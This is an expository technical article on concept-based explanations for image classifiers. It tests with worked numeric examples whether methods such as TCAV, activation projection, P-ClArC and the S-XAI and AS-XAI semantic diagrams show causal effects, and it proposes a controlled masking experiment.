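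For one model, replacing the image editor with another good one lowered the consistency score only from 0.61 to 0.60. Replacing the language model that chose the concepts and judged the answers lowered it to 0.53.

Li and colleagues also automated the choice of concepts. Their agent, based on a language model, proposes an attribute that a classifier might rely on, tests the idea by generating or editing pictures, and revises it if the scores don't fit. They evaluated the agent mainly on 130 models that had been deliberately made to depend on a known attribute. In a further test, the agent found both attributes in 80 per cent of cases when a model required both, but in only 20 per cent when either was enough. The test included only five models of each kind, but the difference is what one would expect if the agent stopped after finding one sufficient attribute.

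When applied to existing models, the agent reported that CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. It checks such conclusions by generating separate sets of pictures with and without the attribute, letting other details vary. A generated classroom may also contain blackboards and children, so this comparison can be confounded too. Editing the background behind the same teacher would be a better test.

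## Testing a concept by changing activations

An analyst can also edit the network's activations instead of repainting the zebra. The analyst runs the original photograph up to a chosen layer, adds, removes or replaces a concept vector in the activations, and runs the rest of the network on the result. This needs no image generator. However, CaCE measures how changing a concept in the picture affects the output, whereas an activation edit measures only how a change along a direction in the chosen layer affects it. The edit doesn't test whether that direction represents the concept.

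### Projecting a direction out

The simplest removal subtracts the part of the activation vector a that lies along the concept vector v, scaled to length 1:

a′ = a − (v · a)v

Afterwards v · a′ is 0. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses this edit to check whether a concept affects the choice between two classes.

Removing one concept this way also removes part of any other concept whose vector overlaps with it. Suppose that in a layer with two units, each unit of stripes adds (1, 0) to the activations and each unit of grass adds (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with 2 units of stripes and 5 of grass then has activations of (5, 4), and projecting out stripes leaves (0, 4). If the class logit equals the first unit's activation, it falls from 5 to 0. The analyst attributes the whole drop to stripes, although grass contributed 3 of the 5.

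Projecting out grass instead leaves (1.28, −0.96), which lowers the logit by 3.72. The two effects add up to 8.72, although the logit is only 5. The negative activation is also a problem, because a layer that replaces negative values with zero cannot produce it, and the later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

An analyst who knows both vectors can instead solve for the two strengths, 2 and 5, and subtract only 2 × (1, 0), which leaves the correct answer, (3, 4). *Contrastive Concept Importance* does something similar in its other kind of removal, changing the concept strengths in a non-negative factorisation and rebuilding the activations from them. The rebuilding is lossy, so the output can change even if the analyst leaves every strength alone. The paper also compares its ranking of concepts with a random one, which is a useful control because removing almost anything may disturb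 the output.

### TCAV as a very small intervention

TCAV's sensitivity S(x) is the change in the class output when εv is added to the activations, divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. It therefore measures the effect of intervening on a direction, and this is the effect of a concept only if the direction represents that concept. The correlational step comes earlier, when the analyst computes v from photographs.

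Replacing the derivative with a full removal doesn't solve confounding if both use the same confounded vector. In the two-unit network that encodes stripes but uses only the mane, the zebra logit is twice the mane unit's activation. Suppose every striped animal in the example pictures also has an upright mane, so that the striped pictures have average activations of (5, 4) and the others (0, 0). The difference of means, scaled to length 1, is (0.78, 0.62). Projecting it out of a zebra photograph with activations (5, 4) leaves (0, 0), and the logit falls from 8 to 0. The sensitivity is 1.25 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. With the correct vector, (1, 0), neither the removal nor the derivative would show any effect.

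Removing a concept completely measures the size of its effect, which the TCAV score discards. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* points out that sensitivity scores do not establish that a concept is either necessary or sufficient for a prediction.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A concept is necessary for a prediction if the prediction fails without it, and sufficient if the concept alone produces it. In Li and colleagues' bench detector, either wood or a beach was sufficient for a high score, but neither was necessary for a wooden bench on a beach.

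In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) tested whether concepts were necessary by setting whole filters to zero. They treated each filter in the last convolutional layer as a concept and learned logical rules from the most relevant ones, such as "the spout is right of the handle" for teapots. They first zeroed the filters that their relevance threshold had excluded, then also zeroed those named in the rules.

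One network distinguished normal faces from faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. Switching off 162 irrelevant filters left its F1 score on test pictures at 0.99, but switching off another 31 that appeared in the rules lowered it to 0.67. A network that called every face normal would also score 0.67 if the two kinds were equally common. The 162 filters serve as a control, so the drop is good evidence that the other 31 were jointly necessary.

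The other results were much weaker. Removing the rule filters didn't change the score for teapots and vases, or for test images of colon tissue. The remaining filters may have carried the same information, and the removed ones could still have influenced the output before the edit, so a failed necessity test doesn't show that a network ignores a concept.

In some removal tests, the way the score is calculated guarantees the result. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) writes a class score as a sum of concept contributions, subtracts the largest ones and reports the average fall in the score as evidence of causal influence. But the fall in each score equals the sum of the contributions subtracted, and it would be the same if the concepts had meaningless names. A more informative test would remove the concepts from the activations and run the original classifier again.

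Activation patching, which copies a component's activations from one run into another, can test whether those activations are sufficient to restore a prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates this on a transformer whose prediction had changed from "vacuum cleaner" to "rain". Copying the original activations into any one of the first three feed-forward modules restored "vacuum cleaner". Each module's original activations were therefore sufficient by themselves, but which concepts they encoded remains unknown.

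### Adding a concept to the activations

Gu and Tresp edited the first fully connected layer of VGG16 for 50,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class. In one edit, they took the unit most often active for that class and raised it to 1.5 times the layer's largest activation. In another, they used the class's SeVec as a mask, keeping the units with high entries and setting the others to zero. Each edit had a random control:

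| Edit | Average change in class probability |
|---|---|
| Raise the most relevant unit | +0.000001 |
| Raise a random unit | −0.0000007 |
| Keep only the concept's units | +0.1929 |
| Keep a random selection of the same size | +0.000004 |

They conclude that concepts correspond to directions rather than single units. The random selection is the right control for the size of the edit, but it surprisingly left the class probability unchanged. Setting many units to zero at random should lower the probability of a class that VGG16 usually gets right. The published threshold is also puzzling because it keeps only units with a SeVec entry above 0.5, and a vector of length 1 can have at most three such entries. The actual edit may therefore have differed from the description.

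A more basic limitation is that the concept was the class itself. The SeVec for "zebra" came from zebra photographs, so the experiment shows that the units usually active for zebras make the classifier more likely to predict "zebra". Testing whether stripes have the same effect would require a vector built from striped things that aren't zebras.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) shifted activations along a direction that separates two classes. The study started from pictures of one class, tried ten step sizes towards the other and kept the best. In the last block of a ResNet-50, the average probability of the target class rose from 0.000 to 0.995. In an earlier block, it reached only 0.375, and steps that were too large lowered the probability again.

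The first figure is less impressive than it looks because only pooling and a weighted sum follow the last block. A large enough step along the direction will therefore produce the target class whenever the direction raises that class's logit more than any other. The result confirms that the direction favours the class, but ordinary photographs may never differ by that much along it.

### Four crops that make a basketball

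Herdt and Otero Baguer also tested sufficiency with pictures. For each ImageNet class, they took 500 images that the ResNet-50 assigned to it, kept the activations that supported the class and factorised them into four concepts. They then searched 11.5 million small crops for the best match to each concept, excluding any crop that the network assigned to the class, and stacked the four crops into one image.

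The network classified these images correctly for 911 of the 1,000 classes. It had labelled the separate crops for "basketball" as "jack-o'-lantern", "volleyball", "volleyball" and "horizontal bar", but it gave their combination a 0.96 probability of being "basketball". With only two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on a hall floor, the probability was still 0.87. The researchers reasonably see this as a bias, since neither crop shows a basketball.

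The exclusion makes the test much stricter, but a crop can still narrowly miss being classified as the class. Suppose each of the four crops has a logit of 5 for "basketball", 6 for the class it was assigned and 0 for the others. Because the network averages over positions, the combined logits are roughly the four crops' averages, which are 5 for "basketball", 3 for "volleyball" and 1.5 for each of the other two. "Basketball" then has the highest combined logit, although it came second in every crop. The test therefore shows that the crops are jointly sufficient, but not that the network needs all four concepts or that people would name them correctly.

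The method failed for Alaskan malamutes. The adversarially trained version of the network labelled all four of their crops "Siberian husky". Contrasting the two breeds directly gave a better explanation, in which three of the four malamute concepts showed grass. When the researchers pasted a patch of grass into 128 pictures that the network had labelled "husky", the average malamute probability rose from 0.080 to 0.100. The increase is small, but a black patch in the same place lowered the probability to 0.071, so merely covering part of the picture is unlikely to have caused it.

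### Minimal sets of concepts

To catch concepts that can replace each other, as wood and the beach did, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* searches for sets:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all other listed concepts are erased.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction.

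"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would work. Suppose stripes add 3 to the zebra logit, a mane adds 3 and hooves add 1, while the horse logit stays at 2. Stripes alone or a mane alone keep the prediction, so each is an abductive explanation. Erasing either one leaves a zebra logit of 4 and keeps the prediction, but erasing both leaves 1 and changes it to horse, so the only contrastive explanation is stripes and mane together.

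Strictly, a set is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same under every combination of the other concepts. With 300 concepts, there are far too many combinations to check, so the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, one run of the network is enough to test each candidate set. They report evidence for the assumption, but a concept that favours a rival class could violate it. In the example, if a saddle added 2 to the horse logit, zebra would still beat horse by 3 to 2 with everything except stripes erased. Restoring the saddle would make horse win by 4 to 3, even though zebra would win by 7 to 4 in the complete picture.

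The concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, so nobody has to collect example pictures. For each candidate set, the program maps the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, erases the concepts there, maps the result back and runs the final layer. The paper compares three ways of erasing:

1. The new method, Ortho, sets the scores v · a of the erased concepts to zero and keeps those of the others, with the smallest possible change.
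2. SPLiCE writes the activations as a sum of a few concepts and rebuilds them without the erased ones.
3. LEACE makes the smallest change after which no linear probe can detect the concept.

None of these methods fully solves the problem of overlap. In the earlier example of stripes and grass, Ortho would change (5, 4) to (0, 7.75), because the second activation has to nearly double to keep the grass score at 6.2. LEACE removes every linear trace of a concept, including traces in correlated concepts. If manes reliably appear with stripes, LEACE has to change the mane unit too, so a network that uses manes but ignores stripes would appear to rely on stripes. SPLiCE often changed VGG19's predictions before it had erased anything, so the researchers dropped it for that network.

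The experiments used CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG19 on photographs of ten kinds of animals and objects and on satellite images. Each search used a group of images with the same outcome, such as trucks that the network failed to recognise. A search often produced hundreds of explanations, but ten or fewer were usually enough to cover all the images. Explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones. For some images of ships, the concept "harbour" alone was a sufficient explanation.

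This means that "harbour" was sufficient together with everything the vocabulary doesn't describe. If the space has 512 dimensions and the vocabulary 300 concepts, erasing all the other concepts with Ortho leaves at least 212 dimensions unchanged, and these may contain much of the information about the ship.

Some common explanations included odd concepts. One for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage", and "fairy" was among the explanations for farmland. The paper treats irrelevant concepts as a sign that the classifier relies on spurious features, but acknowledges that the maps to and from CLIP may be partly responsible. For sausages and ships, an overlap between vectors seems more likely than a real dependence. Pasting a sausage into a picture of the sea would help test whether the classifier depends on sausages.

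### Building causal criteria into training

Rountree and colleagues train a new output stage on top of a frozen network. Their model, CCW-Net, gives each concept its own short vector, called a slot, whose length indicates whether the concept is present. The output depends only on these slots. Extra training losses enforce three criteria:

- **Necessity:** replacing the slot of an absent concept with one typical of its presence shouldn't change the output.
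- **Sufficiency:** starting with every slot at zero, adding the separate effects of the present concepts should give the correct output.
- **Independence:** the separate effects of all the slots should add up to their joint effect.

If the output is 1 with all slots at zero, 4 with only stripes, 3 with only a mane and 6 with both, the separate effects are 3 and 2. They add up to the joint effect of 5, so independence holds. An output of 8 with both would violate it.

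The necessity criterion differs from the usual meaning of "necessity", which concerns removing a concept that is present. It also seems too strict, because a bird classifier that uses red crests should change its answer when a crest appears, yet this loss would penalise the change.

The main measure is the share of the total effect on the output that comes from concepts labelled as present. For the two control tasks, the researchers paired similar inputs that differed in one concept and swapped slots between them. For birds, they set concepts to absent one at a time.

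| Task | With the extra losses | Same design without them | Earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying in formation | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Recognising bird species | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

The earlier models also predicted their concepts with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Two of four concepts are present at a time in the flying task and one of three in the driving task, so an even spread over all concepts would produce shares of 50 and 33 per cent. These results are strong evidence that accurate concept scores don't show which concepts the output depends on. An ablation supports the same conclusion, since mislabelling 10 per cent of the flying data lowered the share from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent while concept accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent.

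Most of the improvement came from the design rather than the causal losses. For birds, the design also biases the measurement in CCW-Net's favour, because the slots for absent concepts are already close to zero, so setting them to zero can hardly change anything. A high share isn't always desirable, because the absence of a red crest can be good evidence that a bird isn't a cardinal.

Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to how the slots affect the new output stage. They make no causal claims about the step from photograph to slot, where a concept score can still depend on the wrong part of the bird.

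### Removing a spurious concept

If a classifier relies on a watermark, projecting out the watermark's vector should make it rely on something else. Delzer and Bender tested this with small ResNet-18 classifiers trained on deliberately biased data. In the versions below, except for the follicles, an irrelevant feature matched the class in 98 per cent of each class's images. Training used 800 images, with only eight in each group that broke the pattern.

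The projection method, P-ClArC, replaces the concept's strength with its average z among images without the concept, instead of with zero:

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

This keeps the edited activations closer to those of ordinary clean images. The researchers then trained the later layers further. They compared the method with RR-ClArC, which penalises the square of TCAV's sensitivity during further training, and with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which edits the training images and adds those in which only the irrelevant feature changed. The table shows accuracy averaged equally over the four combinations of class and irrelevant feature:

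| Task and irrelevant feature | Before | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

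P-ClArC improved accuracy on all nine versions of the datasets, including four with a less symmetrical bias, but it was never the best method. The small gain for gender fits the idea that a complex feature doesn't lie along one direction, though a poorly estimated vector would also produce a small gain. The models were trained further after the projection, so the gains don't measure the effect of the projection alone.

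Delzer and Bender warn that the projection changes every image, including those without the spurious concept. It preserves their classification only if the vectors for the spurious and relevant features are nearly perpendicular. It also treats all classes alike, although a feature that is spurious for one class may be good evidence for another.

RR-ClArC avoids the second problem because its penalty can apply to selected classes. But a network trained this way should have low sensitivity to that vector by design, so TCAV is no longer an independent check. The watermark could still affect the output through another direction, so accuracy on images that break the pattern is a better test.

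Both vector methods also require someone to label which images contain the spurious feature. The researchers tried to find these labels by grouping relevance maps. This worked almost perfectly for background brightness, but it produced no usable labels for gender, and in one group of the watermarked faces only 20 per cent of the labels were correct. Instead of these labels, CFKD needs a reliable way to decide whether each edited image still belongs to its original class. These experiments used a second network trained on unbiased data, which someone with only the biased collection wouldn't have.

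## Whether semantic probability diagrams show causes

AS-XAI's diagrams show scores for the parts of an animal, and the generated sentence gives those parts as the reason for the classifier's answer. Sun and colleagues write that AS-XAI can provide "more causal relationships between semantic information and prediction conclusions", and they list causality as one of three properties an explanation should have. The other two are reliability, meaning the explanation matches the model's internal process, and usability, meaning it doesn't take too much computation.

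They write that causality "ensures that the explanations are comprehensible", which is an unusual definition. Under it, "the network answered zebra because of the stripes" is a causal explanation even if the network uses only the mane, since anyone can understand it. The same explanation is false by the standard behind CaCE, because changing the stripes wouldn't change the output.

Sun and colleagues write that AS-XAI "strictly adheres to the decision-making mechanism" of the network, and that it remedies a lack of strict causality in earlier work. These claims go further than saying that the method's sentences are easy to understand, which there is little reason to dispute. They are claims about the classifier, so they need evidence about what changes its output.

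### Rank as evidence of cause

Their evidence is the rank weight. They say S-XAI describes cause and effect imprecisely because it doesn't analyse how sensitive the network is to each concept, and they present rank as the missing analysis. Sensitivity normally means how much an output changes when something else changes, as in TCAV, but calculating a rank doesn't involve changing anything or using a class output.

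Lin and colleagues did intervene on the network in their pruning experiments, since they deleted filters and measured accuracy. But they retrained the network after each deletion, so the remaining filters could have learned to do what the deleted ones did. A small loss of accuracy therefore shows that retraining can largely make up for the loss of a filter, not that the original network wasn't using it.

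Rank does support one causal conclusion. A map with rank 0 contains only zeros, so if the classifier simply averages the map and weights the result, deleting the filter can't change any logit for that picture. Sun and colleagues found filters with a rank of 0 for primroses and called them redundant, which is too strong because such a filter could still respond to daisies and raise the daisy logit. Deleting it could then make the network mistake daisies for primroses.

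### From the picture to the score

For the diagrams to explain a prediction causally, changing a part of the picture must change that part's score, and whatever the score measures must affect the class output.

S-XAI has some experimental evidence for the link from picture to score. Xu and colleagues intervened on a picture by painting over a cat's eyes, and the eye score dropped. But they published only one example, and units that respond to flat patches of colour would pass the same test.

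A better version would paint over each part in turn and record all three cat scores. If covering the eyes lowers the eye score from 0.8 to 0.2 and the nose score only from 0.7 to 0.6, the eye score is fairly specific to the eyes. If both scores fall to 0.2, it isn't specific to them. Photographs of the same cat with its eyes open and closed would also help, because they contain no paint.

AS-XAI has less evidence for this link. Sun and colleagues also ran an intervention, altering the colour, texture and shape of photographs, but they changed whole pictures instead of one part at a time.

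### From the score to the class

Neither paper's main text nor AS-XAI's supplement reports an experiment that changes one named concept and records the class output. The colour and shape experiment recorded only similarities, and the ablation removed parts of the AS-XAI method, not parts of the images. The two cat photographs that Sun and colleagues call "counterfactual" are ordinary photographs taken from confusing angles. A counterfactual test would compare each photograph with a version in which something specific had changed.

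The omission is surprising for S-XAI, because the network must process each painted photograph to produce its activations. Running the last few layers as well would have given the class output with almost no extra computation.

Xu and colleagues did record class outputs for altered pictures in the genetic algorithm, but they used them only to choose which superpixels to keep. The first round alone tests 50 random selections per photograph, or 15,000 partial pictures for 300 cats. Comparing the average cat probability with and without the superpixels that contain the eyes would have given a crude estimate of their effect. (It would be crude because a photograph with about half its area missing looks unlike the training pictures. The later rounds would be less suitable, since the algorithm has already discarded selections with low cat probabilities.)

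The published cases give some indirect evidence against treating the diagrams as causal explanations. The network gave the white blanket a cat probability of 95.6 per cent and the cat seen from behind 97.7 per cent, although both had low scores on every axis. Neither output therefore required high scores for eyes, nose and legs. Xu and colleagues also mention that the network confidently recognises cats whose eyes aren't visible. They take these cats' low eye scores as confirmation that the semantic space is valid. That is fair for the link from picture to score, but it also shows that the network can often recognise a cat without visible eyes.

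The five eye units may still have had influence in these cases, because a low semantic probability means that the activation ranks low, not that it is small. In the earlier example with ordinary snapshots, where the weighted activation averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.1 corresponds to an activation of about 0.24. This is 79 per cent of the average, so the units could be contributing nearly as much as usual.

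Semantic probability diagrams don't show what produced the classifier's answer. With two classes, the blanket image's 95.6 per cent softmax probability of being a cat means that its cat logit was about 3.1 higher than its dog logit. White fur-like texture or the absence of anything typical of dogs could account for this gap, but the radar map has no axis for either.

### In defence of the diagrams

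The best defence of S-XAI is that its scores come from the classifier's own activations. The five units for each concept are among the 512 that feed the final layers, so they could at least affect the output. A separate program might detect cats' eyes more accurately, but its scores would provide no information about this network.

S-XAI also makes a good choice of layer. *Sparks of Explainability* found that estimates of a concept's importance generally became more faithful towards the end of a network. S-XAI takes its scores from there, where an analyst could most easily work out their effect.

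A diagram can also be useful without showing causes. If low scores on every axis often accompany mistakes, users have good reason to check such predictions by eye, whatever the reason for the association. The blanket's radar map could reasonably be used this way, though nobody has yet measured how often the warning would be right. The map would support a statement like "this picture lacks the usual parts of a cat", but not an explanation of why the network answered "cat".

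### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the link to the class with the materials S-XAI already uses:

1. Choose many cat photographs with visible eyes and paint over the eyes.
2. Make control copies of each photograph, with a patch of the same size and shape at random places away from the eyes.
3. Run every version through the whole network. Record the cat logit minus the dog logit, and the softmax probability.
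4. Subtract the result with the eyes covered from the average result for the controls, then average the differences over all the photographs.

The controls matter because masking by itself can bias a network's predictions. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* warns that this bias can make explanations based on hiding image regions indistinguishable from random explanations.

The control patches should also match the shape of the eye patches. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that removing pixels in a scattered pattern can disturb a network more than removing them in an orderly way. Scattered control patches could therefore lower the output enough to hide a real effect of the eyes.

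With four photographs and invented figures, the logit gaps might be:

| Photograph | Eye score | Unpainted | Eyes covered | Control | Effect of eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Average | | 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

Covering the eyes lowers the logit gap by 2.1 on average, but a patch elsewhere lowers it by 0.6, so the effect specific to the eyes is 1.5. The average probability is 0.81 with the eyes covered and 0.97 with a patch elsewhere, an effect of about 0.15. Ninety per cent of that comes from photograph 4, the only one whose answer changes to "dog". In the other three, covering the eyes also lowers the logit gap more than a patch elsewhere does, but the gap stays large enough that the probability barely changes.

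An average effect of 1.5 would show that eyes matter to this classifier, but not that the radar map explains individual predictions. For that, the scores would have to be higher where the effects are larger, and in the table, photograph 4 has the lowest eye score and the largest effect. Researchers should also cover the eyes and nose together, in case either one alone is enough for the network.

A sample of 100 photographs, the number S-XAI uses for each concept, would probably be enough. If the effects had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of their average would be 0.2.

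Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid the problem of paint by generating artificial birds and leaving out one part at a time. They estimate each part's true importance from the change in the classifier's output, then compare this estimate with the explanation. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (2024) describes the 50 classes, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To test a saliency map, the framework adds up the map's values within each part. In one example, the beak's total is 488, while the eyes' total of 74 is below the threshold for an important part.

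S-XAI and AS-XAI already give a score for each part, so they would fit this framework easily. Poor results on artificial birds would be a serious warning, though good results wouldn't guarantee that the methods work well on photographs of cats.

### The dot-product check

If only one set of weighted sums follows the pooling step, part of the test needs no new pictures. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, use the fact that the logits are then a linear function of the activations. For a semantic vector v, a step of size ε and class weights wₖ, the change in the logit is

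[bₖ + wₖ · (g(x) + εv)] − [bₖ + wₖ · g(x)] = ε (wₖ · v)

The effect is the step size times the dot product of the semantic vector and the class weights. It is the same for every picture because the constant and the picture's own activations cancel out.

Take the earlier three-unit semantic space for cats' eyes, with weights v = (0.6, −0.3, 0.4). Suppose the cat logit weights these units by (0.5, 0.2, −0.4) and the dog logit by (0.1, 0.4, 0.3):

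- effect on the cat logit: 0.30 − 0.06 − 0.16 = 0.08
- effect on the dog logit: 0.06 − 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.06

A step of length 1 along the vector therefore widens the gap between the cat and dog logits by only 0.02. With the snapshots as reference pictures, moving from the bottom of the eye axis to the top takes a step of about 1.5, which would raise the semantic probability from 0 to 1 but widen the logit gap by only 0.03. A reader of the radar map would see a large difference that hardly affects the classification.

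Fel and colleagues prove that in such a layer, several standard estimates of a concept's importance, including gradients multiplied by activations and direct removal, are optimal on three tests of faithfulness. An analyst therefore has no technical reason to use a substitute such as rank. However, the proof is about how vectors affect the logit, so it can't establish that a vector represents eyes.

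S-XAI's paired photographs could help here. If x′ is the painted version of x, then

average of [fₖ(x) − fₖ(x′)] = wₖ · average of [g(x) − g(x′)]

The left-hand side is the average effect of the painting on the logit, and the right-hand side is the dot product of the class weights and the plain difference of means. So with all 512 units, the dot product exactly equals the result of the masking experiment before subtracting the effect of the control patches. Xu and colleagues had nearly everything they needed to calculate the dot product.

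With only five units, the equality no longer holds. When the eyes disappear, those five might lower the cat logit by 1.2, while the other 507 raise it by an average of 0.002 each. These individually small increases would add up to about 1.0, so the logit would fall by only 0.2.

The check may not apply exactly to S-XAI's network. Xu and colleagues sometimes refer to one fully connected layer after the pooling step and sometimes to several. The standard VGG-19 has three, with negative values replaced by zero between them. If S-XAI's network is built this way, the gradient of the logit, which differs between pictures, replaces the weights wₖ. The dot product is then TCAV's sensitivity S(x), and the analyst should report its average size as well as its sign.

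AS-XAI's altered network needs a different version, because its logits are weighted sums of similarity scores. Sun and colleagues keep these weights between −0.5 and 1, so raising one similarity score by 0.1 changes a logit by −0.05 to 0.1.

### The word "because"

Both methods insert "mainly because" by rule. In S-XAI, the words appear whenever the largest difference in semantic probability between the predicted class and its rival exceeds 0.2. The rules use the semantic probabilities and the name of the predicted class, but not the final weights or the size of the softmax probability.

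S-XAI's sentence can therefore stay the same when the causes of the classifier's answer change. Suppose the sentence reports being "sure" that a picture shows a dog, mainly because of its vivid eyes and nose. If someone sets the final layer's weights for all the eye and nose units to zero, and the remaining units still give "dog" the highest score, the semantic probabilities don't change. So the sentence still gives the eyes and nose as the main reason, although the units that produced their scores can no longer affect the answer.

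The "I" in these sentences adds to the confusion, since readers will naturally take it to be the classifier. One AS-XAI template begins "I am not sure whether this is a dog/cat mainly because", which gives a reason for doubt although the classifier may have reported 100 per cent confidence.

An accurate but less appealing description would be "The network classified this picture as a dog. Its scores for a dog's eyes and nose are high compared with other dogs, and higher than its scores for a cat's." The word "because" would be justified if an experiment showed, for example, that covering the eyes and nose lowered the dog probability from 0.99 to 0.60, while covering other areas of the same size lowered it only to 0.97.
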